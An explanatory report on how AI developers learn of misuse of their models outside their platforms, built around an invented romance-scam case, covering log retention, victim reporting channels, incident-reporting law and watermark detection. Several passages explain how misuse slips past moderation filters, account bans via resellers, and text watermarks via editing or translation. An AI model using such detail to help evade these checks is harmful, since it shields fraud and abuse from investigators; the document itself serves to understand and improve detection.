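# How AI developers find out about misuse that happens off their own platforms

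## What a developer can and cannot see of its models' use

Off-platform misuse is the harmful use of an AI model, or of something the model produced, in a place that the model's developer neither operates nor logs. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their models on servers that can record what goes in and what comes out. But a fraudulent message generated on those servers does its harm on a dating site, in a messaging app or over the phone, where the developer cannot see it. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat-intelligence report on misuse it had investigated and stopped, OpenAI wrote that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model.

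### A romance scam from prompt to loss

Romance scams show the gap clearly because they consist mostly of conversation that takes place off the developer's platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. They divide the fraud into a "Hook" (mass first contact), a "Line" (weeks or months of building trust) and a "Sinker" (pressure to put money into a fake investment platform). They mapped one division of about 300 people and found that 87% worked on the Hook and the Line.

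In this invented case, an operator in a scam compound creates the persona of "Elena", a designer in her thirties, to court Martin, a widower.

| Step | What happens | What the chatbot's developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | The operator opens an account, pays by card and connects through a VPN, which hides his location | The name and email he typed, payment details, the VPN's network address, device, browser, times of use |
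| Persona | He asks for a dating profile and a portrait | The prompts, the profile text, the image |
| Conversation | He pastes in Martin's messages and asks for warm replies in natural English | Every prompt and reply, including Martin's own words |
| Delivery | He copies the replies into a dating site, and later into an encrypted messaging app | Nothing |
| Voice | He sends a voice message made with another company's cloning tool | Nothing; the other company may have a log |
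| Loss | Martin sends $40,000 to a fake trading site | Nothing, unless the operator mentions it in a prompt |
| Discovery | Martin takes his screenshots to his bank and the police | Nothing, until someone passes them on |

The upper rows match what OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists for ChatGPT and its other consumer services: account and payment information, prompts and uploads, network address, device identifiers and a rough location. Users can enter false information, and a VPN makes the location unreliable.

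Scammers often give a chatbot more information than the task requires. OpenAI used the name "Date Bait" for a case involving a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The operators had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. Their inputs suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI said these inputs were its main source of evidence, and it could not verify the figures. A developer's estimate of the harm can therefore depend on the scammers' own records, which workers under strict quotas have some reason to inflate.

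A developer that has the text may still not recognize the crime. Elena's messages are kind, and a request to befriend someone breaks no rule. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used moderation filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, the filters caught 0.0% of them. Those filters analyze only the text they are given, so the result applies less to an investigator who can also check an account's payments, network addresses and traffic volume.

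Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio's standing instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money.

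### Four kinds of access, and who holds the logs

Elena's operator used the developer's own app, which leaves the developer a fuller record than any other way of reaching the same model. ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them within 30 days, though it may keep the data of accounts it has banned.

**The developer's API inside another company's product.** An API lets another firm's software send prompts to the model and get answers back. If the operator had used a "dating coach" app built this way, the developer would have the prompts and replies, but the account and the card on file would belong to the app's maker. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs meant for spotting abuse. It also recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code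 that stands for one end user. With that code, OpenAI can block the person behind Elena without blocking the app's other users, but it still doesn't learn who that person is.

Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic instead requires business customers who want its strongest models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone with Martin's screenshots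 could search retained text for a match, which an alert category doesn't allow.

When a large cloud company rents out another developer's models, the cloud company often has the logs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on its Bedrock service for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI the prompts and outputs of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and does the abuse monitoring itself.

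AWS customers can also buy the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Anthropic also runs Claude and processes the data when customers use it through Microsoft's Foundry service. An investigator therefore needs to know which service handled a request, not just which cloud it went through, to know whom to ask.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on private hardware, where the only log is one the user chooses to keep. This also limits what a developer can stop. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to engineer a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work, but the finished platform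 kept running because it used local models.

Unofficial middlemen make it harder for a developer to tell who is using its models. The dating-app studio reached Claude through China-based resellers that rotated its access between accounts. In another of Anthropic's cases, what looked like one customer was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An account in the logs may therefore represent one person, many people, or a small part of one person's activity.

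### Outward from an account, or back from an artifact

Investigators can start with a suspicious account and look for any harm it caused. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse, which it says its automated safeguards and investigators found. The developer then has the prompts but must find out where the results went. The search sometimes succeeds. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that posed as law firms offering to recover scam victims' money, and its staff found some of the invented lawyers on public websites, as well as a site that impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In Elena's case, the developer would search dating sites for her portrait and life story.

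The opposite route begins with an artifact found in the world, such as a message, recording, image, video or piece of code, and the investigator works back to an account. A lead is any information that gives the developer reason to start. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), though the company does not describe what WhatsApp sent. Anthropic (2025) reported that an independent researcher pointed it in 2025 to a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several companies' models to romance scammers and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence.

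Working backward is easiest when the lead contains an indicator, a searchable detail such as the web address of the fake trading site or an unusual phrase. If the operator ever typed that address into a prompt, a search of the logs may find him without any analysis of the writing. But the trust-building stage lasts weeks or months, and a victim may need more time after that to accept what has happened, so logs kept for only 30 days may no longer contain Elena's first messages by the time Martin complains.

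Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of concerning activity: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources (publicly available material). Detection tools mostly prompt inquiries that start with an account. Partners and open sources can supply information that was never on the company's servers, such as Elena's messages as Martin received them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases from each source, so the list doesn't show how many begin outside the company.

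### Was it AI, which model, and who?

Suppose Martin's daughter sends a developer one of Elena's messages. She may want to know whether an AI wrote it, which model did, and who is behind it. An answer to one of these questions rarely answers the others, though people often treat them as one. Many honest people use a chatbot to polish their dating messages, so showing that an AI wrote a message doesn't prove fraud. Identifying the model, or model attribution, narrows the search to one developer's logs or one family of models, but a popular model has many users. Actor attribution means identifying the person or organization responsible. The police might do that from a bank transfer alone and never learn whether a chatbot was involved.

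A single scam can also involve several models, so which model was behind it depends on the artifact examined. On the dating apps that Anthropic investigated, users saw roughly three Claude personas for every real person. The real people were hired workers, who often chose from replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. A separate image model produced the avatars, and the workers made the live video calls themselves.

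The person responsible could also mean the account's user, their supervisor or someone running the syndicate, and an account record may lead only to the user. In the WhatsApp case, OpenAI judged that the network very likely originated in Cambodia and was likely working in or around the city of Poipet. It named no individual, and it noted that people who carry out such scams can themselves be victims of trafficking.

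Investigators look for two kinds of trace to identify which model produced a piece of content. A watermark is a signal that the developer deliberately adds to content as the model generates it, and that a matching detector can read. The image tool that drew Elena might shift the brightness of certain pixels in a pattern too faint to notice, and its maker could then look for that pattern in the copy Martin saved. A fingerprint is an unintended statistical trace in a model's output. If one model wrote "you have no idea what that means to me" five times as often as its rivals, a long run of messages full of that phrase would be weak evidence that they came from that model.

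Tests for fingerprints come in two forms. In closed-set attribution, the method must pick from a fixed list. Given Elena's messages and a list of models A, B and C, it will name one of the three even if model D or the operator himself wrote the messages. Open-set attribution also allows the answer "none of these". Real cases are nearly always open-set because a scammer can use any model, including one released last week, so accuracy on a closed-set test can overstate how well a method would work in practice.

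In a case that begins with Martin's screenshots, the developer generally starts by deciding whether the report contains enough to act on. Its staff check the portrait, the voice message and the text for watermarks and for provenance records, the signed notes of origin that some tools attach to a file. If they find neither, they use fingerprints to work out which model produced each item. They then search that model's logs for the account responsible and use its activity to find other targets. If the model's weights are public, there may be no account to find. The staff pass what they have learned to the developers, platforms and authorities that hold the missing records, and some of it later appears in a public threat-intelligence report.

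## Taking in reports from victims, journalists, researchers and police

Martin's daughter can tell a developer about Elena through a public abuse form. The detective on her father's case can send a legal request for records, a security researcher can write to a contact for reporting flaws, and a reporter can ask the press office for comment. Developers set up most of these channels for purposes other than reporting fraud on a messaging app.

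Researchers have the clearest place to report when they have found a flaw in the model itself. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of help pages, lists public vulnerability reporting and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people who report safety issues for enough detail that staff can replicate the problem. The company also has a form, limited to biological threats, for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many harmful questions. Staff can check a jailbreak by trying it, but they can't rerun a scam that happened once to one man, so they have to look for traces of it in their records. The Telegram bot that a researcher reported to Anthropic in 2025 fell between these cases, since it was a live service that investigators could examine themselves.

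Police use a separate route. Anthropic's *Point of Contact for Authorities and Regulators* gives an email address reserved for officials, and Anthropic divides the data they may request into content, non-content records and emergency disclosures. In Elena's case, the content would be the operator's prompts and the model's replies, and the non-content records would include his sign-up details. But a detective who knows only the name "Elena" can't tell the company whose records to look up. If police seize a suspect's phone, it may show which app he used and the email address he signed up with.

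Hotlines handle some of the worst image abuse. Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* refers to mandatory reporting to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for this material. Google directs people to StopNCII if real intimate images of them are circulating, and the service helps stop those images from spreading across platforms. Both services exist to protect the person pictured, and a developer whose model made a fake image may never hear of the case.

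### What the public forms accept

People who aren't customers mostly have to use web forms. OpenAI's *Report Content* and Anthropic's form are general-purpose. Google has one for people to report that someone else has put their face in an AI image or video. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) covers intimate images, as does *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, from the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, describes a form for illegal content of any kind.

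| Company | What an outsider can report | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible policy violations or illegal content | A web address where there is one; for illegal content, a detailed reason and if possible the law broken |
| Anthropic | Content in shared Claude chats or in Claude's outputs | A reason to think it breaks Anthropic's policies or local law |
| Google | An image or video of the person complaining, made with the Gemini app | The file, a personal Google account, a selfie check, and to be 18 or over |
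| Microsoft | Intimate images of the person reporting, shared without consent | The image and its web address, and to be 18 or over |
| ElevenLabs | Allegedly illegal content | No login |
| xAI | Intimate images in a Grok chat or image link | The link and a short description; no account |

Most of these channels would be little help to Martin's daughter. The conversation took place in a messaging app, so she has no web address to give OpenAI, though she could describe the conversation in the box for additional information. OpenAI also has reporting buttons for conversations, shared links, custom chatbots, ads and forum posts, but only on its own products. Google's form depends on a selfie that matches the face in the image, and nobody can supply one for Elena because she doesn't exist. xAI's instructions start from a Grok link, which she doesn't have. ElevenLabs would accept a report about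 the voice message, and ElevenLabs' *Safety* points to a public classifier she could use first to check whether the company's tools had made it. If the scammer used another company's voice tool, she would have to report the message elsewhere.

Google's form is unusual because an automated system tries to identify the file's source before the person can submit a complaint. If the system finds that Google's AI didn't make the file, it blocks the submission. This saves staff from reviewing complaints about other companies' images, but if the system makes a mistake, perhaps because copying has damaged the file, a real victim can't submit the form. The form also doesn't accept audio.

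A report made inside a product comes with more evidence than one from outside it. In Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, users can press a feedback button, and trained moderators review the prompt and the output. Someone who received the output elsewhere doesn't have the prompt. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. This helps when a perpetrator has published the link, which scammers have no reason to do.

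Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside reports. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and an abusive former partner could use an abuse form to get someone's account closed. OpenAI makes people attest that their report is truthful and given in good faith. Anthropic reserves the right to stop processing notices from people who frequently send unfounded ones, after warning them. Google uses a selfie check to guard against strangers complaining in somebody else's name, but this means asking a person who has just been humiliated online to upload a picture of their face.

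People who report misuse may not find out what happened. Google tells complainants that it can't currently update them on its investigation. OpenAI promises on its form to confirm receipt, and if it acts, it notifies the owner of the content. A stalker who gets that notice may guess who complained, even though OpenAI keeps the report itself confidential.

### What makes a report usable

The exact text of the messages is often the most useful thing an outsider can send, because it may contain an indicator such as the address of Elena's fake trading site. A summary such as "she told him about an investment" gives staff nothing to search for. Full sentences also help when the operator edited the chatbot's replies before sending them, because some of the original phrases may remain.

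The time of each message narrows the search, provided the report includes the time zone, because Martin's phone shows his local time and the logs may use another. Sender details, such as a phone number, profile name or payment address, can connect his case to other victims'. The original file matters most for pictures and sound, because it may contain a watermark or provenance record. Google asks complainants to send a video in the most original format they can download from the source.

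Much of this is lost before anyone thinks of making a report. Messaging apps often compress pictures and remove their metadata, the information attached to a file about when and how it was made. A screenshot is a new file, and its metadata describes Martin's phone. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a cloned voice loses a lot of detail. Most people also don't record their calls. If the daughter plays a saved voice message aloud and films it with a second phone, the recording picks up noise from the room.

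Reports can also easily lose context. Google's complaint form accepts one image or video and, optionally, one web address and one screenshot. That may be enough to report a single fake nude. But a romance scam unfolds over months, and a screenshot of Elena asking how Martin slept would look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the rest. Martin may also have deleted the early messages out of embarrassment.

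### Why victims seldom write to the developer

Most victims don't know which company to write to. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexually explicit images and videos that a man had made from photos of them. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported that the material wasn't labeled as AI-generated and that the girls found it disturbingly lifelike. According to the lawsuit, the man used an unnamed app rather than Grok itself, and the complaint cites law enforcement for the claim that the app ran on xAI's model.

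Police found the material through the suspect, whom they arrested in late December. They took his phone and learned that he had uploaded images to several platforms to trade for explicit images of other minors, according to Fortune (2026). He had also made images of at least 18 other girls. The teenagers' lawyers said they brought in outside experts to establish that the images came from xAI's technology. A teenager with only the picture could not have done any of this, and even the app's name wouldn't necessarily have led her to xAI. The lawsuit came about eleven weeks after the arrest, and xAI did not respond when Huo asked for comment.

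If another company's AI made the image, Google advises people to find the policy of the platform that created it, so victims must first work out which platform that was.

Even people who know the answer may need to contact someone else more urgently. Martin wants his bank to stop the transfer. A person shown in a fake nude wants it taken down, usually from a site the developer doesn't control. The US Take It Down Act has strengthened victims' ability to get such images removed. X's *US Take It Down Act* explains how victims can demand removal without an X account, and Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* describes easier reporting as the law came into force. A successful notice removes the picture from one service, but the person who made it may still have access to the tool.

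In OpenAI's Cambodian scam case, the lead came from WhatsApp, although OpenAI says the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some victims may have complained to WhatsApp, which could then have passed on what it learned under its own name. Anthropic lists four sources for its own investigations, and victims aren't among them.

### How long action took

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page dates the incident to January 24 and reports more than 45 million views before removal. Reporters at the technology site 404 Media traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pictures of celebrities. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson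 who said on Friday, January 26, that the company was investigating. On Monday, January 29, Microsoft announced that it had "introduced more protections", according to Columbia Journalism Review.

According to Windows Central, a Microsoft employee had already warned the company in December 2023 that Copilot's image generator was producing sexual and violent content, and later wrote to Microsoft's board and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The employee's examples differed from the Swift images, so acting on them might not have closed the same loophole. Still, Microsoft changed Designer within days of a story that the White House had commented on.

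A stalking victim in San Francisco says she waited much longer. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological assessments of her. One gave her a score of 31.2 out of 120, and he sent it to her family, friends, business associates and managers. On November 13, 2025, she emailed OpenAI's support and trust-and-safety addresses. She gave his name and email address, forwarded one of his own messages to the company, offered more documents and asked for a permanent ban.

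She had given OpenAI an identifier it could use to find the account, which most victims can't do. She knew the identifier only because he had copied her on his correspondence with the company and sent her the documents. She had not seen his chat logs when she sued.

OpenAI replied the next day from its support address, in a message signed with only a first name. The company called the report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was under review. Doe alleges that she heard nothing more. The threats grew worse, and in January 2026 police arrested the man, who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, 146 days after her email and one day before she filed suit.

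OpenAI said it suspended the account when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the reply that Doe quotes from November. Her email may have stayed with customer support and never reached anyone who could investigate. On April 13, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. Most victims have neither the money nor the time to seek such an order.

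The company could also have checked her report against the account's history. Doe alleges that an automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and that OpenAI deactivated it and rejected the man's appeal the same day, then restored his access the day after. She says he then emailed the trust-and-safety team a link to one of the reports about her. If those claims are correct, an investigator who opened the account in November would have found both the earlier flag and her name.

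The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers including OpenAI, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that an institution can have a way to receive reports but lack the capacity to act on them. It recommends named staff and clear procedures, in proportion to the number and severity of reports an institution expects.

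The gap between five days and 146 doesn't establish how developers generally treat famous and unknown people. Microsoft changed a filter, which didn't require deciding who was telling the truth, while OpenAI had to judge one person's accusation against another. But the quality of the evidence doesn't explain why Doe's case took longer, because she had identified the account, whereas 404 Media could identify only the tool and the places where people shared the images.

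### What the rules require

In the European Union, the most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as a tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 9.1, signatories agree to look for serious incidents in outside sources, including incident databases, research papers, social media posts, and police or press reports.

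To make serious incidents easier to report, signatories must also tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties about direct reporting channels, "if available". A developer therefore has to publicize an existing channel, but this measure doesn't oblige it to create one.

Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for an initial report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

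- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough, without proof. But the deadline never starts if the developer doesn't connect the harm with its model, so a developer with weak intake has less to report.

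Image abuse could fall into the fifteen-day group, which includes serious harm to mental health. Doe describes panic attacks and thoughts of suicide, and a European victim with similar symptoms could fairly argue that her case qualifies. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that xAI signed the chapter, and that its Appendix 1.4 names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks for signatories to identify. The AI Office can open an investigation based on those commitments. Scams are harder to classify. Losing $40,000 is serious for Martin, but he and a regulator might disagree on whether it is "serious harm to property". Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

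California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. New York will allow 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, but its law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the New York law closer to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

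Ordinary scams and image abuse fall outside both laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts California's threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, which is 25,000 times what Martin lost. The amended New York text, from the State Senate, mentions "theft by false pretense", which describes his case well, but only in its definition of catastrophic risk.

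California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes the same arrangement in New York. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Martin's daughter could give the date and description, but she might struggle to explain why the incident qualifies. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

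The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow definitions. It argues that broad ones would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious cases, and that companies should share lesser incidents voluntarily. The concern about volume has some merit, since an agency that received a report of every AI-assisted dating scam would need a very large staff. But the Forum's sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to the models themselves and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. An ordinary romance scam doesn't clearly fit any of those categories, so neither the state laws nor the voluntary agreement gives a developer much reason to pass it on.

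### What journalists find and what they miss

Because developers hear so little from victims, they depend a good deal on the press. Reporters can find abuse that is posted publicly, is easy to understand and involves someone famous. The Swift images met all three conditions. In 2026, reporters asked xAI and X about sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The companies didn't answer, but they soon removed the material, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Audio also gets attention when the voice is well known, as with the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden.

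Outside researchers can work on a larger scale, but they need public material. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* analyzed data collected from X on January 7, 2026, when people were using Grok to manipulate pictures there. It found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse, and it identified full or partial location data for 20 of the most frequent offenders. This was possible because the posts were public, whereas nobody outside the messaging app could count Elena's conversations in the same way.

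Incident databases don't fully correct for this. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents draws on news sources, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Microsoft Copilot Designer Reportedly Generated Inappropriate AI Images*. A developer that followed the EU Code and checked both news reports and databases would read some of the same stories twice and still miss fraud that stayed private.

Journalists can find misuse that a developer's own monitoring misses. When they trace a harmful image to a tool, they have found something that the tool's filters let through. A company that uses similar methods to block requests and to search its logs may miss the same abuse both times. 404 Media's reporting showed Microsoft a weakness that people were already exploiting, and closing it made the tool harder to misuse against other celebrities. Text filters also miss abuse. The three that Gressel and colleagues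 tested caught none of the romance-baiting dialogues. But a reporter would see Elena's messages only if Martin was willing to show them.

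## Checking images, audio and text for watermarks and provenance records

A developer that has Elena's portrait, voice message and texts should first check whether an AI company marked them on purpose. A mark usually identifies the company, while the fingerprints in unmarked content can at best show that one model is more likely than another to have produced it. The check takes seconds, and Martin's daughter can often run it on the portrait herself before deciding whom to write to.

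Companies can attach a signed record to a file or put a watermark in the picture, sound or wording itself. OpenAI does both for images, because a record holds more detail and a watermark is harder to lose.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. When an image generator finishes a picture, its software writes a manifest, a block of data that records the tool, the time and what the tool did. It also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. The company behind the generator signs the manifest, including the hash, with a private key that only it holds, and attaches a certificate that links the key to the company.

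To check the record, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means the picture has changed since the company signed it. The program then uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the signature fits the manifest, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted issuers. Nobody without the private key can write a new record that passes these tests in the company's name.

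OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking API, lists four results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. Under the C2PA standard, a valid manifest has a sound signature and a matching hash, and a trusted one also comes from a signer on the trust list. OpenAI counts its credentials as detected only if the manifest is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. Cameras can write Content Credentials too, so a manifest alone doesn't show that AI made the picture.

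The sample result in the documentation gives the issuer, the model ("gpt-image") and the generation time to the second. With that time, an investigator could search a few seconds of logs instead of months. But OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break the provenance record, so the copy Martin saved from a dating site may well not have one.

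### Invisible marks in pictures and sound

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In a simple textbook version, the company's software secretly assigns each pixel a random value of +1 or −1. It then brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody can see. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pixel's secret value and averages over all the pixels. This average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel.

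The mark is much easier to detect in a large picture. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50 steps, the average over a million pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the mark is 20 standard deviations above chance. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.5, and the mark is only two standard deviations above chance. About one unmarked picture in 44 would score that high by luck.

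Cropping also shifts the pixels out of line with the secret pattern, so a practical system has to find the pattern again. SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, places and finds its marks with trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) describes a checking portal that highlights the parts of an image or audio track most likely to contain a mark. This would help if someone had pasted an AI-made face into a real photograph.

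Audio watermarks make similar changes to the sound, too small for a listener to notice. OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds for its checker and warns that shorter ones may not give a result. A voice message in which Elena only says good morning could therefore be too short to test.

### Marking text through word choice

A text watermark changes how the model picks its words. A language model normally assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which replaces that draw with a small tournament among candidate tokens.

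Suppose the model is writing one of Elena's messages and has reached "I have been thinking about". The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to give every possible next token a set of scores, each 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. It then draws eight candidates using the model's usual probabilities. In this invented example, it draws "you" five times and three other words once each.

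| Candidate | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| us | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| your | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tonight | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The software pairs the candidates at random. The higher score wins each match, and a random choice settles ties. In round 1, "us" and "your" each beat a "you", "tonight" ties with a "you" and is chosen at random, and the last match is between two copies of "you", so "you" advances. In round 2, "us" beats "your", and "tonight" again ties with "you" and is chosen. In the final, "tonight" beats "us", so the message reads "I have been thinking about tonight".

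Martin would see an ordinary sentence. But the tournament favors words with high scores, so a long marked text contains more 1s than chance would produce. A detector with the same key can work out each seed from the four tokens before a word, look up the scores of the word that actually appears, and average them:

Score = (sum of all the scores) ÷ (number of rounds × number of tokens scored)

Unwatermarked text averages about 0.5. "Tonight" has two 1s out of three, but half of all words would score at least that high by chance, so one word can't show whether the text is watermarked.

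The tournament doesn't make the writing noticeably worse to users. When each match has two candidates, the model's word probabilities stay the same when averaged over all seeds. Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

A short message contains too little text for reliable watermark detection. Suppose that marked text scores 0.55 on average with three rounds. The score of an unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √(3 × tokens scored). A 16-token message leaves only 12 tokens to score, because the detector uses the first four to work out a seed. The standard deviation is then 0.083, which is larger than the 0.05 that the watermark adds to the average score. If the company sets its threshold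 so that it flags only 1% of unmarked texts, it will catch only about 4% of marked messages this short.

With 300 scored tokens, the standard deviation falls to 0.017, and the detector catches about 75%. An investigator could get 300 scored tokens by combining 25 of Elena's messages, as long as the same model wrote them all and the operator copied them exactly. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per word, although each extra round adds less than the last.

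A text watermark also works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. If only one word makes sense, all eight candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. The watermark is therefore easier to detect in a romance scammer's warm, rambling messages than in an arithmetic answer or a computer program.

OpenAI watermarks text with its own method, textGrain, which prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities and uses a secret key to select one for each token. On psychology passages, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token samples and 95% of 400-token samples, with a target of 1% false positives, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics. In a test across the EU's official languages, the detection rate ranged from 69.0%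 for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian, though OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where it is weak.

Editing makes detection much less reliable. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. The design of SynthID-Text shows how this can happen. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so the score counts only if all five survive. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the scores still count (0.75⁵). An operator who translates Elena's messages into another language can destroy the pattern without knowing it was there.

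Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false hits than real ones when a company checks a lot of text and little of it carries the company's watermark. Suppose it tests 10,000 reported passages, of which 100 are watermarked. At 80% detection it finds 80 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked passages, so more than half of its hits are wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more watermarked text, so a hit on one passage is better used as a reason to search the logs than as proof.

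### Which companies mark their output

Google had watermarked over 10 billion pieces of content with SynthID by May 2025, according to Kohli. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* reported that a year later the total exceeded 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already begun marking videos from its Cosmos models with SynthID, and by May 2026 ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao had adopted it too. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also named Apple as a partner.

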